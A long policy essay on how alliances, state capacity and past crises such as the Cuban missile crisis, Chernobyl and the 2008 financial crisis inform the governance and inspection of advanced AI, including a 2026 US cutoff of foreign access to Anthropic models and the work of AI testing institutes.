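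Taiwan began its nuclear weapons program after China's first nuclear test in 1964. American pressure made it stop extracting plutonium in the late 1970s. The United States then ended its defense treaty with Taiwan, and Taiwan quietly resumed the work. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of it, and Washington had the main research reactor shut down. Taiwan still depended on American weapons, even though the treaty had ended.

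Pressure worked in these countries because they needed what the United States could take away. It achieved much less with France, which had decided not to rely on American protection and tested a bomb in 1960, or with Pakistan, which kept enriching uranium after Washington cut off most of its aid in 1979. A strong state that makes its allies less dependent therefore loses some of its power to restrain them.

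Harsh words from Washington may not be enough on their own to make an ally start a nuclear weapons program. The EastWest Institute's *False Alarm?* found little sign of nuclear proliferation among American allies more than two years into President Trump's first term, and suggested this was because American troops had stayed in place. An anxious ally can also look for a second protector. France and Finland held the first meeting of a joint nuclear steering group in October 2026, according to a notice listed beside the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

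### From bombs to AI

A country that loses confidence in an ally may build its own AI, stop sharing what it learns about safety, or stop helping to control the supply of chips.

In most race models, extra racers add danger, but an ally's laboratory is an unusual racer because neither side minds very much if the other wins. Armstrong and colleagues' two-team model represents how much each team minds the other winning as "enmity". A leader with a lead of only 0.1 can stay completely safe if enmity is also 0.1. If the alliance breaks and enmity rises to 0.4, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 75%. In this model, a broken alliance can therefore do harm even if nobody starts a new program.

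Some arithmetic also shows what sharing is worth. Suppose testers in two countries each find 60% of the dangerous faults in a model, and what one team misses is unrelated to what the other misses. Together they find

$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 84\%$$

If the countries stop talking, each is back to 60%. Real teams use similar methods and miss similar things, so the gain from talking would be smaller in practice, but talking costs very little compared with building another laboratory.

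Chip controls depend on allies even more, because no single country makes everything an advanced chip factory needs. According to the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to keep chipmaking machines from China. If either country withdrew, China could buy machines that American companies don't make. A future agreement to limit AI by counting chips would need the same countries to cooperate.

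Writers disagree about how much these controls have achieved. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argues that three years of restrictions failed to open a lasting gap between the United States and China and may have sped up China's progress. It cites the rise of Chinese models with downloadable weights on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, from under 2% of traffic to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But these figures measure popularity, and cheap models can be popular without being the most capable. A commentary from VUB, a university in Brussels, calls the shortage of chips the main reason China has not matched the United States.

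Losing access to an ally's AI models is more disruptive than losing its nuclear protection, because people use the models every day and the supplier can cut them off within hours. American nuclear protection was a promise about a future war, so an ally could keep hoping that the United States would honor it.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone to comply.

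Officials cited security concerns because they believed someone had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. But the order applied to allies as well as enemies. Read literally, it would have covered even safety testers working for allied governments. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, says that requiring a license for every foreign person on these legal grounds is unprecedented.

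On June 26 the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos. Public access to Fable returned on June 30, after 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the department kept the power to withdraw access again.

Europeans had called this possibility a "kill switch", according to Fortune (2026). *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) describes how politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for AI that Europe controls.

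Europe's drive for independence began before the cutoff. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) came out on June 3, nine days earlier. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, justified the package by saying that the EU "cannot afford to depend on others" for technologies that keep hospitals and power grids running, according to the news site TechRound. Europeans also had a grievance from May, when Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported that Anthropic had left the EU out of the preview of Mythos. The June order probably strengthened an existing policy, as the McMahon Act did in Britain.

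Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €200 billion for data centers by 2036 and another €120 billion for chips, but explains that most of these figures are targets for money the EU hopes to attract. The European Future AI Lab, a joint venture of governments and companies, is a more direct step toward an independent developer. It is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of just over €1 billion and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027.

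A laboratory that starts so far behind is unlikely to make the leaders hurry. The plans could still matter if they succeed, or if officials start to believe they are in a race. Euronews reported in *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) that an EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the two countries. A government that believes such a deadline has a reason to treat long safety tests as an obstacle.

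But the alliance has not broken. In late June, while the two models were still off, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with the Americans where they could and "build around what we can't". In November, ten governments signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists Britain as the only European signatory. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, did not sign, though that doesn't show that it has stopped enforcing its controls.

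### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments share safety methods with each other mainly through a network of ten members that began in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 its name changed from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

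Removing "safety" from the network's name may matter less than the reasons the American government now gives for taking part. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency, says its AI center participates to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and promises to keep advocating for American interests. Those aims are compatible with good testing, but they give the government less reason to share a finding that embarrasses an American company.

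The network survived the June cutoff. Its members, still including the United States, met in Seoul in July and completed their first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out everything a model can do. In an accompanying article, the Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards.

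The members are therefore sharing testing methods, which is useful but easy to agree on. The details a government most needs about a dangerous model are often ones that testers withhold from the public. Allies who trust one another can share them privately. In the 1950s, Britain had the general American warning about graphite but not the operating records. If the network published guides while its members kept their worst findings to themselves, they would be in a similar position.

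In November 2026 several members promised to go further by signing the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and to create a public collection of them. The Dutch list has nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The American government is not on it but could still join, since the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) invites more signatures. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

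Working relationships between allies may hold up better than political ones. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that European and American cybersecurity specialists still trusted each other after the cutoff, thanks to years of joint operations. AI testers have had only two years to build similar trust.

### Is one dominant developer safer?

Some people would welcome more independent developers. If advanced AI gives its owner overwhelming power and only one member of an alliance has it, the others are protected only for as long as that member's government wishes. CEPA, a Washington research organization, warns that the "trusted partners" plan lets Washington grant or remove access at will. In *Dependence Day?*, France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, fears that AI could become a scarce resource that a handful of actors control.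 A second democratic developer would give allies an alternative and make it harder for a small group in one capital to use AI against their own country's citizens.

This is a serious argument, and the June cutoff made it stronger. But a developer far behind the leader offers little protection, and one close behind makes the race tighter and more dangerous. More developers may reduce the chance of lasting tyranny but increase the chance of losing control of AI. The case for having more of them depends on which danger is greater and on whether the new developers would remain friendly to the old ones.

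Allies might get much of the protection without adding another competitor to the AI race. The VUB commentary proposes that Europe give up full independence in return for guaranteed access to American models, computers in Europe to run them on, joint safety testing and emergency rules that don't suddenly exclude allies. Europe has something to trade, as Britain did in 1958, because American chip supplies depend on Dutch machines. But Washington would have to give up its power to cut allies off at short notice, which it chose to keep when it lifted the controls in June.

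## State capacity in war and emergency

A government that can't rely on its allies can still inspect AI developers on its own territory if it has the staff, money and legal powers. People who worry about crises expect an emergency to reduce these resources, while their critics expect it to increase them. Wars and emergencies have done both, and political scientists have tried to work out when each happens.

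### Measuring what a government can do

*Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman 2021) defines state capacity as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state: defending against outside threats, keeping order, running the basic services an economy needs, and raising revenue. Nobody can observe this ability directly, so Hanson and Sigman infer it from 21 indicators of three kinds of capacity: extractive (the ability to tax), coercive (the ability to enforce the law and hold territory), and administrative (the ability to organize, which takes competent officials and good records).

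They treat every indicator as a noisy sign of one hidden quantity:

$$x_{kit} = c_k + \lambda_k\, y_{it} + \varepsilon_{kit}$$

Here $x_{kit}$ is indicator $k$ for country $i$ in year $t$, $y_{it}$ is the country's capacity in that year, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, $c_k$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_{kit}$ is error. The estimated capacity scores are the ones that best fit all the indicators together. There are 8,254 yearly scores between 1960 and 2015, ranging from about −2.3 for the weakest states to 3.0 for the strongest.

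Heavy dependence on tariffs is a sign of low state capacity, because a few officials at a port can collect them, while an income tax requires records on millions of people. Total revenue is also a sign of capacity, but it is harder to interpret because a capable government may choose to tax lightly.

Hanson and Sigman also tried to measure the three kinds of capacity separately but could not get stable estimates, probably because states that are good at one are usually good at the others. But the numbers of soldiers and police are only weakly related to overall capacity. The quality of a country's official statistics has a correlation of 0.83 with its overall capacity, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.26 for soldiers per person and 0.03 for police. Weak governments often expand their armies because they are weak, so a country that doubles its army in a war has not necessarily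 become better at anything else.

The index was checked against an earlier study in which economists mailed ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and recorded whether and when they came back. Among countries with the same income, a score one point higher on the index was associated with a return rate about 21 percentage points higher and with letters coming back 69 days sooner.

A high score on Hanson and Sigman's measure of state capacity doesn't mean that a government can test an AI model, which takes a few hundred unusual specialists. They also deliberately measure a state's abilities rather than its choices.

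### When war strengthens a state

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war built states, which in turn waged more war. Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. As cannon, fortresses and permanent armies became more expensive, rulers needed more money to survive. They bargained with the subjects who could pay, and set up offices to collect taxes and keep records of land and people, which were also useful in peacetime.

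Selection may explain some of this pattern. Suppose that 50 of 100 states are strong, and that war eliminates 40 of the weak ones. The share of strong states rises from 50% to 83%, although no government has become more capable. Conquest rarely eliminates states today, so if selection explains much of the European record, modern wars should build less capacity than that record suggests.

Besley and Persson (2008), in *Wars and state capacity*, argue that the effect of war depends on whether the enemy is foreign or domestic. Suppose the group in power can spend 10 on a tax office that will later bring in 20. If a foreign army threatens, the revenue will go to defense, which protects the group even if it has lost power by then, so the investment is worthwhile. In a divided country, whoever governs will spend the revenue on its own supporters. A group with a 40% chance of staying in power can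 then expect only 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is less than the 10 it spent, and the revenue may go to its enemies.

The model in Besley and Persson's *The Origins of State Capacity* predicts that the prospect of foreign war generally increases investment in the ability to tax, and that civil war reduces it. International data on conflict and taxation broadly fit these predictions. The paper also finds that political stability and inclusive institutions encourage this investment. But causation could also run the other way, since governments that tax well can afford foreign wars and weak governments are more likely to face rebellion.

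Latin America is the usual counterexample to Tilly's claim that war builds states. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), the sociologist Miguel Centeno argues that wars there left governments in debt, without the tax administrations that wars had produced in Europe. The new republics of the nineteenth century had few officials when they began to fight, and their elites often feared the poor, or one another, more than the enemy. Governments paid for their wars with foreign loans, customs duties and printed money. Chile gained a nitrate-rich desert when it won the War of the Pacific in 1883, and taxes on nitrate exports then let it cut taxes at home.

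Debt does damage when a government borrows to avoid taxing. Britain borrowed enormous sums to fight Napoleon, but it had a tax system that could pay the interest.

The distinction between foreign and civil war may also be too simple. In a preliminary study of the Americas and Europe in the nineteenth century, Goenaga, Sabate and Teorell (2018) found that a war's intensity and duration mattered more for revenue than its type. Revenue rose after both kinds of war if the fighting was intense enough, but most wars of that century were too small and short to have much effect. *External threats, political turnover and fiscal capacity* sets out a theory in which a foreign war can also set off a civil war, as happened in Russia in 1917, because some groups don't regard resisting the foreign enemy as a common cause.

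Hanson and Sigman's scores are similarly mixed. Between 1975 and 2015, capacity fell most in Somalia, Libya, Venezuela, Syria, Kuwait and Iraq. Somalia, Libya and Syria had civil wars, but Kuwait was invaded and Venezuela had no war. Capacity rose most in Uganda, Bolivia, Rwanda, Lesotho and Nicaragua, and three of those five had terrible civil wars during the period. They started from a low level, and in Uganda and Rwanda one side won outright and then had a reason to build state capacity.

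The evidence best supports a conditional version of Tilly's thesis. An outside threat strengthens a state if it can already tax and recruit and its main groups agree that the enemy is worth resisting. Internal conflict and debt usually weaken a state, at least until one side wins. The United States and China can both tax and recruit, so either could come out of a foreign war with a stronger government. A crisis that turned Americans against one another would probably weaken the US government.

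### Powers that outlast the emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect in which the American government grows in each crisis and shrinks afterward, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. People get used to the new powers, and the officials and businesses that benefit from them defend them.

The US income tax is an example of state capacity that outlasted the war it was expanded for. About 4 million Americans paid it in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945. In 1943 Congress made employers deduct it from wages, and they still do. Federal spending rose from about 10% of national income in 1940 to over 40% in 1944 but was back near 11% by 1948. The expanded tax system was still in place when the Cold War created a new use for it.

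Emergency laws outlast the emergency, and later governments use them for purposes that nobody had in mind. President Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a law from the First World War. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed for the Korean War, to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of their safety tests to the government.

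Higgs meant the ratchet as a warning about liberty, but it also supports the counterclaim that crises build stronger states. The AI example shows a weakness in that argument. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the oversight after 15 months, even though the emergency power it was built on had survived for 73 years. States can also grow stronger without an emergency. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest tax systems, although it armed and raised taxes during the second.

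Speed matters more in building state capacity for AI than it did for the European kings Charles Tilly studied, who had centuries. The American income tax spread in about six years, but that was during a total war, and the government was hiring clerks. Experts in AI testing would be much harder to recruit, because AI developers want them too.

### What the pandemic showed about preparedness

The Covid-19 pandemic strained nearly every government at once, soon after experts had scored them on how well they would cope. The United States ranked first in that assessment, the 2019 Global Health Security Index.

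Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021 in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*. Official counts miss many infections, so they used estimates based on deaths, hospital records, reported cases and antibody surveys. They adjusted these for conditions that officials can't quickly change, including season, altitude, population density and income. Then they tested whether any of 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society was correlated with the remaining differences. With 28 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce one or two false findings, so they lowered the threshold to 0.05/28, or about 0.0018.

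The preparedness scores had no meaningful link to infection rates or to the share of infected people who died. Government effectiveness and state fragility, the measures closest to Hanson and Sigman's index, had no meaningful link to either outcome. Burundi and the Dominican Republic had low preparedness scores but did well on both.

Countries where people had more trust in one another and in their government had fewer infections. Trust in other people accounted for about 17% of the variation in infections between countries, and trust in government for about 7%. Countries with less corrupt governments also had fewer infections. If these links are causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections (plausible range 24% to 51%). Doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13% (6% to 18%).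 In richer countries, trust was also associated with higher vaccination rates, but not with the death rate among infected people.

Bollyky and colleagues say that their study was not designed to find causes. Low trust tends to go with inequality and corruption, which could be causing the harm instead, and the background factors left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained. The finding that government effectiveness made no difference is also open to doubt. In Hanson and Sigman's data, capacity has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income per person, so adjusting infections for income removes part of any effect capacity had.

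Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, compared excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, in 183 countries. Before they adjusted for age, countries that scored as better prepared on the index seemed to have slightly more excess deaths (a correlation of 0.11). After the adjustment, better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths (−0.39), and the correlation was stronger for government effectiveness (−0.60). But the result for preparedness did not hold with estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, and some of the researchers worked for the organization that sponsors the index.

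Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that better-prepared European countries had higher death rates early in the pandemic and lower ones by July 2021. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, divided 59 countries into advanced and emerging economies and found that most of the link between preparedness and lower deaths disappeared within each group. They conclude that preparedness scores mainly reflect broader strengths that richer countries have.

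General capacity probably saved lives, but a country's score on a list of plans and laboratories was a poor guide to how it would perform. The finding about trust may not apply as well to AI, because overseeing advanced AI takes the cooperation of a few companies rather than the millions of people needed to stop an epidemic. That oversight depends on whether the companies tell officials the truth, and whether officials could find out if they didn't.

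### Who can check an AI model in late 2026

In 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie explains in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the center became the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

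ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year. IFP, a Washington policy institute, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. If one expert costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 experts and leaves nothing for computers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks the center needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June, a House committee approved his bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

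The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST, the center's parent agency, has been filling in.

The center has also stopped publishing its test results. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on June 26 about reports that the center had been ordered to stop. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Being closer to the president could both let politics influence the findings, as critics fear, and bring the center more money, as others hope.

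This reflects a choice about priorities, not war, a shortage of money or a general lack of state capacity. The United States could easily afford $100 million, and its June order to Anthropic showed that the government has strong powers when it wants to use them. But it is much easier for the government to stop a model than to determine whether it needs to.

Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has ample resources but relies on developers for access to their models. The Associated Press put its budget at about eight times the American center's, or roughly $80 million a year, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025 but kept testing the most advanced models. Britain set it up in 2023 without any power to demand a model, so if a developer stopped cooperating in a crisis, the institute could be unable to test that developer's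 new models.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to order developers of general-purpose models to hand over documents, give access for testing and correct faults, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also make them withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover (€600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion) or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

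Developers of the most advanced models have to address the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and losing control of the models, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24.

But the unit that would test the models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Gao adds that by March only eight member states had named a contact point for enforcement, though the deadline was the previous August. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, to December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

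The law mainly covers models that developers offer in Europe. The Office would find it much harder to regulate a model that a company used only in its own laboratories in California, where AI that speeds up AI research would first appear.

### State laws and federal bills

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report any serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report dangers. Developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use only internally, which helps fill the gap in Europe's law.

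New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first to require annual independent audits, but these don't begin until 2028.

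These laws depend mostly on what developers write down. The pandemic is a reason for caution, because the preparedness index also relied on public documents. Outsiders can use a published framework to catch a developer breaking its promises, but only if they learn what the developer did.

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place:

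- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft for discussion, would station government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the whole race lasts in Gan's model. If that model is roughly right, a law passed after a frightening incident could take effect too late, and much would depend on the staff and powers already in place. For now the federal government relies on voluntary promises, including the accord that companies signed in September, and it has not explained how it will check that companies keep them.

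### A strong state can also race

Building state capacity could backfire. A government that can tax, recruit and command is also better able to race to build advanced AI, and a crisis gives it a reason to. The Manhattan Project was a major achievement of state capacity, and so was Mayak, the Soviet plutonium complex, though it harmed the people who lived nearby.

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which one team of Harvard students argued for using that power, on the grounds that falling behind was the greatest danger and the country should not slow down to wait for Congress to write proper laws. Their opponents replied that speed alone does not produce security, and that AI could outgrow the institutions meant to govern it.

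Let $R_0$ be the risk of catastrophe if the state stays weak, $R_c$ the risk if a strong state uses its strength to check AI developers, and $R_r$ the risk if it uses that strength to race. If $q$ is the chance that it checks, a strong state is safer when

$$q > \frac{R_r - R_0}{R_r - R_c}$$

Suppose the three risks are 20%, 10% and 35%. Strength then helps only if $q$, the chance of checking, is above 15/25, or 60%. A war could raise state capacity but push $q$ below 60%, which would make the stronger state more dangerous than the weaker one.

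There are reasons to think the case for state capacity is stronger for AI than it was for the atomic bomb. In the 1940s only governments could pay for a bomb, so without a strong state there would have been no bomb. Private companies already pay for most AI development, and they will race whether or not the state is strong. A government can speed them up by pooling chips or making it easier to build power plants, but only a government can force them all to accept inspections.

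The objection is also much stronger against some kinds of capacity than others. A national AI project would give a frightened government the means to race, while Obernolte's $100 million would mostly pay for people who test models. Even testing has some military value, since anyone who discovers that a model is good at hacking has found something an army would like to use. President Trump's executive order of June 2 gave instructions to the head of the National Security Agency. That agency both protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has a reason to want to use the model it is supposed to be checking.

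## When crises have produced agreements

A government that inspects its own AI developers still has a reason to race while its rivals are racing, so lasting limits on advanced AI probably need an international agreement. The best argument that a crisis would help is that leaders have several times signed agreements within months of a frightening event, after refusing them for years.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

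In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to negotiate through ordinary diplomatic channels, which sometimes delayed their messages by many hours. Kennedy's advisers received two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what he intended.

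*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how quickly the two governments dealt with this afterward. The United States proposed a direct link on December 12, 1962, the Soviet Union accepted on April 5, 1963, and they signed an agreement on June 20. It was the first arms control agreement between the two countries alone. But someone had raised the idea without success as early as 1958, and *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*, published by the German political foundation KAS, notes that both sides had put measures against accidental war into draft treaties early in 1962.

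*Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes the longer history of the ban on nuclear tests. Talks began in 1958 and stalled over inspections, which the Americans demanded and the Soviets regarded as spying. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which countries could detect without inspections. The Soviet Union had just resumed such tests and refused. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

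Even after the missile crisis, the talks did not succeed at once. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections, and the Americans wanted more. On June 10, 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. On July 2, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators finished the text in ten days, and ministers signed it on August 5. The treaty was close to what Moscow had turned down 22 months earlier.

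The historian Jon Buchleiter sees this as a reason for optimism. He writes in *Crises as Catalysts* that before the crisis, a new American arms control agency had worked on a ban that did not require inspections, so the proposal was ready when the leaders wanted one.

Sarah Bidgood, who studies nuclear crises, is more doubtful. *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility* (Bidgood, 2022) argues that mistrust after the Cuban missile crisis made progress almost impossible for eight months, and that the crisis inspired no new approach to disarmament. She has since compared several Cold War crises and found that arms control followed only some of them. When it did, she thinks the main reason was that the leaders already believed in it, as Kennedy had long before the missile crisis (*Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today’s Nuclear World*, Bidgood, 2025). A president who had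 more faith in a larger arsenal could respond to the same kind of crisis by building more weapons.

Some people did draw that lesson from Cuba. In 1983 Ronald Reagan attributed the Soviet retreat to America's huge nuclear superiority. According to *Breaking with Moscow*, Time's extract from the memoir of the Soviet defector Arkady Shevchenko, anyone who opposed the buildup of nuclear weapons would hear "Remember Cuba?" Between 1962 and 1968 the American stockpile grew by almost 16% and the number of Soviet warheads nearly tripled.

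The test ban also did less than it seemed to. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but testing continued underground, and Kennedy had won his generals' support by promising them plenty of it. With the most visible part of the arms race gone, the public lost interest in a full ban. Governments did not finish negotiating one until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

The hotline carried whatever the leaders chose to send. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the American and Soviet governments exchanged 20 messages while they tried to arrange a ceasefire. In one, the Soviet premier threatened military action, and President Johnson responded by moving a fleet toward Syria.

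### Chernobyl and the banks

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. That summer, diplomats spent four weeks in Vienna negotiating two conventions. Governments adopted them on September 26, five months after the explosion. One requires countries to warn others about an accident that could spread radiation across a border. The other sets out how countries ask for help and give it.

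These texts were not new either. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had worked on both subjects, and the agency published guidelines in 1984 and 1985. These were voluntary because governments would not accept anything binding. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, gives the IAEA part of the credit because it provided a place to negotiate. It also helped that neighbors would probably find out if a country hid a large accident, as they had with the Soviet Union.

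Both conventions deal with what happens after an accident. Governments did not adopt a convention on keeping civilian nuclear power plants safe until 1994, and it has no penalties. Promising to report an accident costs a country very little, but promising to rebuild or close its reactors could cost billions.

The financial crisis of 2008 produced agreements even faster. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, and two months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, held their first summit. Their finance ministers had been meeting since 1999. In April 2009 the leaders promised about $1.1 trillion to support the world economy and turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board. Basel III, a set of stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold, followed in 2010.

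The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *The System Worked* (2014) that these institutions were effective. World trade and output at first fell about as fast as they had after 1929, but they recovered much sooner, and governments mostly avoided a trade war. In the 1930s, governments had raised tariffs against one another, and the 1933 world economic conference in London ended without a deal. A severe crisis therefore isn't enough to make countries cooperate.

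Cooperation in 2008 was also imperfect. At the first summit the leaders promised not to put up new trade barriers, but by the following March the World Bank had found that 17 of the 20 had done so, though mostly in small ways. Wilkinson and colleagues add that poorer countries had little say in the new rules. Still, governments had reason to cooperate, because every large economy was losing money at the same time and none could hope to come out ahead. A government that expects to win the race to advanced AI has much less reason to do so.

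### When fear was not enough

The atomic bomb frightened people at least as much as the Cuban missile crisis did, and the United States had a detailed plan for controlling it. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from uranium mines to reactors. It could inspect any country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

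Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would destroy their bombs first and discuss inspections afterward. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July while the talks continued. At the end of the year, a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

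The American government feared that other countries would eventually get the bomb, while the Soviet government feared the existing American monopoly. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, and by then the Soviet Union had already begun work on the Mayak plutonium complex.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) says the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up, but that China should want limits on AI now because it is behind and could be attacked. He thinks Stalin had less to fear because Truman's government was more restrained than today's. He may be right, but the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it chose to build in secret. Fear of an attack can be a reason to build faster and in secret as well as a reason to negotiate.

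The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that a country can sign an agreement and secretly break it when others cannot check compliance. The convention came out of a thaw in US-Soviet relations, not a crisis, after President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. It had no inspections, and within about two years the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a large organization that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front.

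In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The accident was close to the kind of warning shot that some people hope for with AI. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the weapons program continued for more than a decade. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military cause in 1992.

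A second scare also failed to produce an agreement. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections. That autumn, anthrax sent through the American mail killed five people. In December, with the attacks still in the news, American diplomats tried to end the inspection talks.

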